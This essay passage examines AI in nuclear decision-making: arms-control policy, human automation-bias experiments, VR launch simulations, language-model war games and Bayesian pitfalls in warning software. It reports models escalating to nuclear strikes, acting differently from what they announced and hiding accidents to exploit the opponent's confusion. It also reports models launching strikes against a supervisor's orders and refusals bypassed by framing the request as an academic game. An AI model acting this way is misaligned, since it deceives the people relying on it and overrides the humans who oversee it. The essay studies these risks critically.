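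In July 2024, Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues proposed a more broadly worded amendment in the US Congress, to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions (Congressional Record, 2024). It did not become law in that form. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the policy clause of Section 1638, under which AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The clause lists the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires human action. It does not mention the information behind those decisions.

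The missing word may not mean much, because senators file many amendments that never get a vote. But the advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications and "ensures" that people keep final authority. The text can't ensure this, because the policy clause sets an aim and provides no inspection or penalty. AGORA, a database of AI laws, records the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", a form that lawmakers use to express a view.

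Congress seems to have given the subject less attention in the following year's defence act. LawAI, a research group on AI and law, lists the act's notable AI provisions, including a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None is specifically about nuclear weapons, though the act is long and may contain smaller provisions that are.

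Resolution 80/23 goes furthest towards covering the information behind a decision. In it, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and did not limit this to the launch. The preamble expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", shorter response times and misleading AI outputs. The Assembly also asked nuclear states to publish policies, but this request focused partly on the decision to use nuclear weapons. The policies were to affirm that these systems would remain under human control and would not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

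The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine states that voted against it, according to the United Nations record. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. No nuclear-armed state therefore voted for the resolution, although its text quoted commitments that four of them had already made.

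American officials explained their objection most clearly in response to a companion resolution on military AI in general. They told the Assembly that it risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. They may have objected to the nuclear text for the same reason. They may also have objected because control and oversight of whole systems would extend to classified warning networks, whereas a government gives up almost nothing by making a promise about the launch decision.

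*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first such meeting under UN auspices, which followed from the companion resolution. The General Assembly also put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for its 2026 session. In November, Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three governments were seeking an agreement on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The agreement would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a subject Biden and Xi had already covered in 2024. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and it did not report that the governments had reached an agreement.

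## How people judge when a machine advises them

Those who promise to keep a human in control of nuclear decisions assume that the human can judge what the software reports. People misjudge such reports in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

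Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both cost lives. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of too little trust. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although, according to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. This account is slightly simplified. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system's data showed the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

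### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft on a screen was friendly or enemy. They learned to look for three features of the wings and tail, and practised on five images with feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden.

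After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the team member as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They decided at random whether each recommendation was correct, so team members described as well tested were no more accurate than the others.

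People's willingness to take the AI's advice depended on their background in AI, measured by a score that combined factual knowledge, familiarity and use. People with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with middle scores and fell to 16 per cent among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

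Few participants are at the top of that scale, since only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The rate also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall to 16 per cent could mean that people judged the advice better or that they rejected good advice. Another result suggests better judgement, because among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately. In that group, the share of correct outcomes rose with AI background from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

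People with above-average trust in AI were much more likely to change their answers if they were told that the algorithm was well tested, while those with low trust largely ignored this information. A confidence score on a warning display might therefore have little effect on the officers who most distrust the software.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

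| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, by the researchers' count | 44.4% | 45.1% |

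Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, by either measure. The adjusted estimates account for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and their margins of error do not overlap, but the cadets' figures are based on only 20 mistakes by cadets. In the paper's summary statistics, the overall rate of changed answers is 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public. These rates are about twice those in the paper's text, but the gap between the groups is similar.

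Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI probably explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also more worried about AI than the public was, and less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, which affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose two answers are equally likely, the participant is right with probability p, and the adviser is right with probability q. If they disagree, the odds that the participant is right are p(1 − q) to (1 − p)q, so the participant should switch whenever q is greater than p. Someone who is right 52 per cent of the time should therefore defer to almost any competent adviser, while a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the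 time should defer only to an adviser who is right more often than that.

The advice was right about half the time, but nobody told the participants. Some of what the researchers count as automation bias may have been a reasonable response by people who knew they were guessing. Adjusting for practice scores partly addresses this problem, but five practice images measure skill only roughly.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and made almost no distinction between an algorithm and a human. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be right in real work if the description were true, but in the experiment the description carried no information, and the cadets believed it anyway. Officers who learn to rely on stated confidence could be misled by a missile-warning tool whose confidence score nobody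 has been able to check against a real attack.

### Did participants distrust the AI?

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from over-trusting the AI does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The count behind this conclusion probably exaggerates distrust. The researchers recorded participants as following advice only if they changed their answers, so someone who was right from the start and kept the answer would seem to count as rejecting correct advice. The totals support this reading. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, about four-ninths of them with AI advice, for a total of roughly 524 advised rounds. The results table covers 516, so it must include many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

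If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, the cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, or nearly nine times in ten. That is hard to believe unless most of them had already given the correct answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from the cadets' confidence in their own first answers. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about over-trust than about distrust.

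Neither experiment gave participants the adviser's reasons. On the effect of giving reasons, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A tool that displays its reasoning could therefore make an officer more likely to accept a mistake.

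### President for fifteen minutes

Presidents also judge advice under pressure, mostly from people. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation of a president facing a missile warning. They called it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that carries the president's codes. In *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (2020), Weiner explained that deterrence theory assumes leaders can weigh costs and benefits rationally, while research on decisions under stress suggests that they often do not. She also cited the long-standing criticism that land-based missiles push leaders towards launch on warning because they are vulnerable.

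*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual-reality simulation that begins with an alarm and a voice telling the player, as president, to follow a military officer. Warning systems report missiles heading for the United States. The player has 15 minutes to choose between retaliatory strikes that would kill 5 to 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a notice from Kütt's institute, IFSH. The player does not learn whether a cyberattack or a technical fault caused the warning. Julian Borger of the Guardian tried the simulation and recalls being advised to delegate launch authority to the vice president in case he died (*'15 minutes to save the world'*, ISPR's reprint of his report). The simulation ends when a military aide shows the player the launch codes.

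Weiner and Kütt collected their data in late 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project. Kütt told the Guardian that the great majority chose one of the three strike options and "only very few decided not to respond", but Riles writes in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds launched, even when they had heard that the alarm might be false. The two accounts may describe different groups of participants.

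Even two-thirds is twice the one-in-three average chance of a launch that Barrett and colleagues' formula gives for a serious false warning in calm times. But the players had no good way to resolve their doubts, whereas in 1980 SAC could phone NORAD and ask what its sensors had detected. The simulation shows what people do when they know a warning may be wrong but cannot check it.

Weiner believes that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and habits, and protect military assets before human lives. Some players may also have chosen a strike because they thought their role required it. Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, helped design and fund the project, so it is useful that others can examine the evidence. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited transcripts of the sessions and the interviews that followed, for release from December 2025.

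### What the list of options does

The players mostly chose from the options they were given, which apparently did not include doing nothing. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which Weiner later tested whether this mattered. More people chose not to launch when the list included that option, and many of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that these people had wanted to refuse but lacked the presence of mind to say so.

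Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM, and the psychologist Paul Slovic found that adding an option can also make a strike more likely. Their surveys adapted an earlier experiment about a war with Iran, in which Americans could save 20,000 of their own troops by killing either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. More people chose the smaller strike when the larger one was also listed. Some of them had refused to strike when their only choices were the smaller strike or no strike. Marketers call this the decoy effect, in which adding a worse option makes another option look reasonable.

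The same team also varied the context. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Post and their colleagues report fourteen online surveys. Some scenarios mentioned no expected American losses from continuing the ground war, and others gave figures of up to 40,000 deaths. Support for nuclear use rose with the losses, but some people favoured it even when the scenario mentioned none. The respondents were considering how to end a war with a non-nuclear country, so their answers are poor evidence of how anyone would respond to incoming missiles.

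The result about lists probably applies better to a real alarm, because the president would also be choosing from a list, in this case STRATCOM's prepared plans. The adviser who presents them may think the president's option to decline is too obvious to mention.

Researchers disagree about what a better list would reveal. Weiner's reading implies that some people have a settled preference for restraint, which a complete list brings out. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente argue in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that people construct their preferences in the moment, partly from the options they see. If so, whoever writes the list has some influence over the decision, even if "do not launch" is at the top. Software that suggested options to a commander would have the same influence.

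Another remedy is to give the president more advisers. NTI's *Risky Business*, a summary of the survey research, includes a proposal to require wide consultation before a president uses nuclear weapons first. That would help in a slow crisis but do little in the 15 minutes after a missile warning.

### From volunteers to warning crews

Missile-warning crews differ from these volunteers in several ways, some of which could make them rely on a machine more and others less. Participants in the aircraft experiments looked at the image and answered before the adviser did. A warning officer usually sees the computer's conclusion first and may never look at the raw data. People who have not yet formed an opinion are easier to persuade, so the experiments may understate how much an officer would rely on a machine.

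They also tested only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues say they could not measure the other form, failing to act because the machine raised no alert. If missile-warning software discards a real track as false, the officer has no advice to accept or reject.

Real attacks are also far rarer than enemy aircraft were in the experiment. If the prior is 1 in a million, as in the worked example of Petrov's alarm, a tool that correctly classifies 99% of both attacks and non-attacks would still produce about 10,000 false reports of attack for every true one. An officer who rejected every report would almost always be right, but would appear extremely averse to algorithms.

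Crews learn from experience to doubt strange numbers, as NORAD's officers were quick to do in 1980. Better software could weaken this habit. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were constantly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. A filter that removed most false tracks would give officers good reason to trust the remaining alarms but less practice at spotting a false one. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warned that users of an opaque warning system might surrender their judgement to it in a crisis. They also thought that well-designed automation could give leaders more time.

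Participants in the aircraft experiments worked alone, while a warning crew can argue and phone other command centres. Talking to others helps only if someone has different information, as NORAD did in June 1980. A team also follows procedures whatever its members believe, as SAC's crews did in 1980. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing orders told staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, the orders would cause the harm, not any individual's bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

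No experiment can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear crisis. The cadets received a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey and lost nothing by misidentifying a plane. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Paul (2026) argues that mental shortcuts become especially harmful in a crisis, when information is incomplete and the consequences are grave. But Horowitz and Kahn mention research suggesting that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. Petrov's report of a malfunction may be an example of this caution.

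The virtual-reality results may apply to presidents better than the aircraft results apply to watch officers. Presidents, like the students and policy professionals who wore the headsets, do not work regular shifts that would teach them what a false alarm looks like.

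## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In Weiner and Kütt's simulation, volunteers wearing headsets played the president. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play the leaders instead. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning as they played, so readers can follow how each used its information about the other side's intentions.

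Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

On each turn, both models simultaneously chose from a list of 30 actions. Payne adapted the list from the escalation ladder of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who described conflict as a series of steps. The list runs from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a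 lead of five points won the game.

Each model also received a briefing on the opposing leader. Alpha was told that Beta's leader was erratic and hard to predict, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, but that there were significant gaps in this intelligence. Beta was told that Alpha's leader was inexperienced and obsessed with credibility, and that Beta had better intelligence on Alpha's capabilities than on Alpha's intentions. Every turn, the models saw what their opponent had announced and then done over the last five turns. A major nuclear deception stayed on a separate list for longer, losing about 15 per cent of its weight each turn.

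The models then assessed the situation and the opponent's honesty, forecast the opponent's next action, and finally announced an action and chose one to take, which could differ from the one they announced.

### Threats, limited use and all-out war

The paper reports the 95 per cent figure that made headlines for two different results. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Signalling can be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

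| Level reached, or anything above it | Games in which either side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% (both sides in 95%) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited use: a nuclear strike on a military target | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat: targeting major cities and demanding surrender | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out war: attacking the capital and population centres | Three attacks in all | 0% | 7% | 14% |

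The model columns give shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game against itself.

Some press accounts did not make these levels clear at first. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opened by saying that the models "launched nuclear strikes" in 95 per cent of scenarios. It distinguished limited strikes from all-out war only later, and there it attributed Gemini's figure for limited use to GPT-5.2. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* was clearer, reporting limited use in 20 of the 21 games and three strategic strikes.

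Even the figure for limited use may be slightly too high. On Payne's scale, a threat against cities scores 850 and a limited strike only 450, so a model that made the threat without firing anything would count as having reached limited use. Payne reports three cases of a state making such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, and doesn't say whether a strike followed.

Gemini deliberately chose one of the three all-out attacks. The other two came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these two attacks as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text explains that they were not.

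No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7 per cent. Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after any nuclear action. For limited nuclear use and above, the main text gives a rate of 18 per cent, but an appendix gives 4 cases out of 28, or about 14 per cent.

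The models also differed in how reliably an opponent could predict their actions from their announcements. At low levels of conflict, Claude did roughly what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once the conflict became nuclear, Claude usually went further than it had said, though never beyond threatening cities. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and it could go further at any level of conflict than it had said.

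### What a deadline changed

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. With a deadline, its median peak action rose from deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward to a level between threatening cities and giving a final warning. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

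In one game, the two states were competing for rare earth minerals, and mining permits would go to whichever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

The number of games was small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of four open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. If those nine cases had fallen at random among the twelve games, a split this uneven would have occurred about 2 per cent of the time.

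A bigger problem is that the deadline games also used different scenarios. In one, the models read that defeat would mean the end of their government and that "all options must be considered". In another, they read that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The minerals game is better evidence because its stakes were lower, though its rules still gave the loser nothing. A model that was behind near the end could recover only by escalating further than its opponent, so the rules rewarded moves like GPT-5.2's late strikes.

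An American president responding to a missile warning also faces a deadline, about seventeen minutes after launch in Blair's timetable. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) therefore treats the effect of deadlines on models as one of the findings most relevant to policy, since a test in one scenario may not reveal how a model behaves in another. A model that gave cautious advice without a deadline might give very different advice when its instructions include one.

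### Intelligence about the other side's intentions

In the First Strike Fear scenario, the models read that the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear attack and that intelligence agencies had high confidence in this. Both sides appear to have received the same text, although neither had yet acted. Like the KGB officers looking for signs of a NATO attack in 1983, each model started with a false report about its opponent's plans.

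Playing Alpha in this scenario, Claude did not accept the report. It pointed out that its standing briefing gave only moderate confidence in the intelligence, with significant gaps, and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Claude first returned its forces to their starting positions, and its opponent, Gemini, de-escalated in response. Claude then slowly increased pressure and won.

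Gemini also had Alpha's briefing in a game against GPT-5.2. It wrote that "the window for preemptive action is closing" and launched an all-out attack on turn 4. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.2 had by then announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row and was already using nuclear weapons. But Gemini treated GPT-5.2's behaviour as proof of the plan described in the original report, without considering that GPT-5.2 might also have received a report of an imminent attack.

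Payne found the models' assessments of their opponents "remarkably perceptive". Some of this insight came from the briefings. GPT-5.2, for example, described Gemini's leader as erratic and dramatic, with "dangerously high risk tolerance", repeating Alpha's intelligence file on Beta almost word for word. An officer who received this description from an advisory tool might mistake it for independent confirmation of the file.

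### Forecasts and remembered bluffs

Payne measured how far each forecast was from the opponent's actual action on his scale. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. He counted a forecast as exact if it came within 50 points, and 66 per cent of Claude's did.

These scores are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. Every conventional option, from a diplomatic protest to general mobilisation, lies between 3 and 100. A model that forecast a border raid, which scores 50, would therefore count as "exact" whichever of these options the opponent chose. Near the top, a forecast that is wrong by one step can be off by 150 points. The large underestimates are more informative. Between 6 and 11 per cent of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points below what the opponent did, and GPT-5.2 had the highest share.

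Some of the worst mistakes came from assuming that an opponent that had bluffed before would bluff again. In turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was about one point from victory, and GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat. Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking" and expected nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said and forecast a conventional mobilisation, just before the strikes that the accident rule turned into all-out war.

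The record of bluffs was accurate, but it came from turns when GPT-5.2 could hold back with little disadvantage, so it was weak evidence of what the model would do when holding back meant losing. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, though he says this may not have been deliberate. Either way, an analyst who judged an adversary by its behaviour in calmer times could likewise misjudge what it would do in a crisis.

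### Accidents that nobody explained

Accidental escalation happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident was told about it. Payne's instructions prompted that side to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever disclosed an accident. Some wrote plans to use the confusion, for example by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

The opposing models treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to a well-known human bias, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances. The mistake was understandable, because the models had no information that distinguished an accident from a choice. An explanation might not have helped much, since announcements in the game were often false. Still, the side that knew about the accident never sent one, whereas Norway did send a letter notifying Russia of its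 1995 rocket launch.

### Earlier and later simulations

Language models had escalated in simulated conflicts before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for nations that could trade, negotiate, invade or use nuclear weapons. All of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were more common than escalation and nuclear strikes were rare. Payne's games began in the middle of a nuclear crisis and rewarded escalation, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

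Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 107 national security experts, playing in teams, with language models that simulated such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and changed significantly with the scenario, according to a passage quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Payne makes the stronger claim that the models were significantly more aggressive. Lamparth's game had no nuclear options, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), and Payne's had no human players. Neither study therefore supports Chris McGuire's claim on ChinaTalk's podcast that models in war games resort to nuclear weapons substantially more often than people do.

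Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models in 2025, including GPT-4o and o1. They found that the models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported more encouraging results from two simple changes: lowering the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and adding an instruction to reflect on de-escalation. Each cut violent escalation by more than 80 per cent, and the added instruction reduced nuclear actions to zero. But nuclear actions had been rare from the start, averaging 0.08 per nation per simulation over ten runs, so their disappearance is weak evidence of how the instruction would work in a crisis like Payne's.

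The wording of a question also affects a model's answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites an earlier finding that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes a model's decisions. It therefore repeats each question, shuffles the answer order and varies single sentences in otherwise identical scenarios. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* tested nine models in a game where only the language of the prompt varied. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, so officers in two allied countries could get different advice from the same software about the same crisis.

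Some models in the language study also refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but took part when the researchers presented it as an academic game. A refusal in an ordinary chat is therefore poor evidence of what a model would do inside military planning software.

### How much the games can show

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, who designs war games at Berkeley, raise the most basic objection, which is that war games exist to study human judgement under pressure. When models play each other, researchers learn about the models and very little about how human leaders would behave. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict a real crisis between governments. It matters less for anyone who plans to use these models as advisers, because they need to know how the models behave.

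Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because they learn from published writing, in which the best-known works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that models never read about. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training texts. Payne thinks that training with human feedback, in which people reward the answers they prefer, made GPT-5.2 more restrained until a deadline overcame that restraint. Panda and Reddie instead present his hypothesis as an explanation of why the models escalate.

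Players may also use nuclear weapons in a game because it is only a game. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that designers sometimes set up a scenario to lead to nuclear use because they want to study what happens afterwards. He added, "Some people just like to pretend to use nukes." Payne had reminded the models of the consequences of nuclear war, but under his rules mutual destruction occurred only if both sides launched all-out attacks in the same turn. A model that launched first could still win, whereas a real leader would expect the other side's surviving missiles to hit back.

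The results may also become outdated quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon, and the Claude model he used was from May 2025. The later studies changed the design instead of repeating his tournament, so it is unclear whether current models would play the same way.

Payne expects models to advise human strategists more and more, but he told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests a different use for highly capable systems, which is to help leaders explore where escalation tends to get out of hand. That would require models that escalate much like real governments, and these simulations have not established that they do.

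The models' choices of action in Payne's game produced the headlines, but no government is known to have let a model make such choices. The models also assessed their opponents and forecast their next moves, which is much closer to the work of an advisory tool. Gemini's forecasts before GPT-5.2's strikes would matter to a commander even if the software could not launch anything. In one, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat. A summary that omitted this warning would have given the commander the wrong forecast without the reason to doubt it.

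## What an AI support tool should be told, and what it should show

An officer who reads a machine's assessment of an attack needs to know what information the machine was given. If both have seen the same intelligence report, their agreement may feel like a second opinion, but it adds no independent evidence. How much a tool should be told about strategic intent therefore depends on what the tool does and what its user already knows.

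### Three kinds of tool

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts, summarises or interprets information, or suggests options, for a human who makes the decision. In nuclear warning, such software may classify sensor signals, combine several sources into one picture, or use a language model to summarise reports and infer intent.

A classifier categorizes what a sensor has detected, as Northrop Grumman's missile-track software does. If it had information about the political situation, it could sound an alarm on weaker evidence, because faint signals are ambiguous and a real launch is likelier in a crisis. But officers might then count the same intelligence twice, once in the alarm and once in their own judgment, as they might with an operator who had read it. Engineers can keep political news out of a classifier, which is hardly possible with a human analyst. The software should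 still receive physical context, including the angle of the sun, the condition of the sensor and whether a test is running, because these affect how often it gives a false alarm and have nothing to do with anyone's intentions.

There is a stronger case for giving strategic context to a fusion system. Agahi points out that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military knowledge needed to judge whether the launch is a threat. Saltini and colleagues describe tools that already compare missile tracks with intelligence databases to assess whether an alert is genuine. But a single combined answer can hide a conflict between the sensors, or hide that most of the alarm came from the intelligence.

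A language model that infers intent needs context, and it should also be told what its own side is doing. In November 1983, a model given only reports on Soviet forces would have had no explanation for why they were arming. The main objection to using a model to infer intent is that nobody can check the inference in a few minutes. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, lists confabulation, in which a generative model confidently presents false content, among the main hazards. An officer can check a doubtful missile track against radar but has no similar way to check a doubtful account of an adversary's purpose. Even a summary can slip into inference, for example by turning "launchers have left their base" into "launchers are preparing to fire".

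### Counting the same warning twice

Suppose intelligence agencies have issued a strategic warning that is 1,000 times more probable before an attack than in ordinary times. Take the calm officer's prior from the Petrov example, 1 in a million, and the same satellite alarm, with a likelihood ratio of 9,900. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each ratio once:

0.000001 × 1,000 × 9,900 = 9.9

The odds of an attack are about 10 to 1, which leaves roughly a 1 in 11 chance that the alarm is false.

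Now suppose the software has read the warning and reports a single ratio for everything it knows, 1,000 × 9,900 = 9.9 million. The commander has read the warning too, and so already puts the odds of an attack at 1 in 1,000:

0.001 × 9,900,000 = 9,900

The apparent chance of a false alarm has now fallen from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 10,000, even though nobody has learned anything new.

In general, if the prior odds are O and the likelihood ratios are C for the context and S for the sensors, the correct posterior odds are O × C × S. Counting the context twice gives O × C² × S, which is too large by a factor of C. This error does not depend on the prior or the quality of the sensors, so a better satellite would not reduce it. It is largest when the intelligence warning is strongest. If an analyst further down the chain had also let the warning influence a report, C would enter three times and the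 odds would reach 9.9 million to 1.

Counting reassuring context twice causes the opposite error. If a notice of a research launch makes an attack 100 times less likely, and both the tool and the officer adjust for it, together they will treat an attack as 10,000 times less likely and might dismiss a real missile.

### Reporting sensors and context separately

The remedy that follows from the formula is for the tool to report S, someone else to report C, and one person to combine them once. A commander who sees 9,900 from the sensors and 1,000 from the intelligence can recognise that he has already counted the second figure.

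A tool that gives only a final probability does not let the user separate the sensor evidence from the prior. A reading of 91 per cent could come from strong sensor evidence combined with a prior of 1 in 1,000, or from weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, combined with a prior of one in two. If the tool also shows its starting odds, the user can divide the final odds by them to recover the strength of the sensor evidence. In the first case, this is 9.9 ÷ 0.001 = 9,900.

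The rule is exact only if sensor data and context are independent once we know whether there is an attack, and often they are not. Countries may hold more exercises and missile tests in a crisis, which makes a detected launch weaker evidence of an attack than in a quiet month. A tool that ignored context would then overstate S. It is therefore better for the classifier to report only whether there is a missile, and for the warning centre to judge how many missiles are launched for harmless reasons that week.

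Officers will not do this calculation in the three minutes they have, but software can do it for them, provided it shows the result for several priors. An officer who sees that the same alarm can mean a 1 per cent or a 91 per cent chance of attack, depending on the prior, knows how much of the conclusion comes from earlier beliefs.

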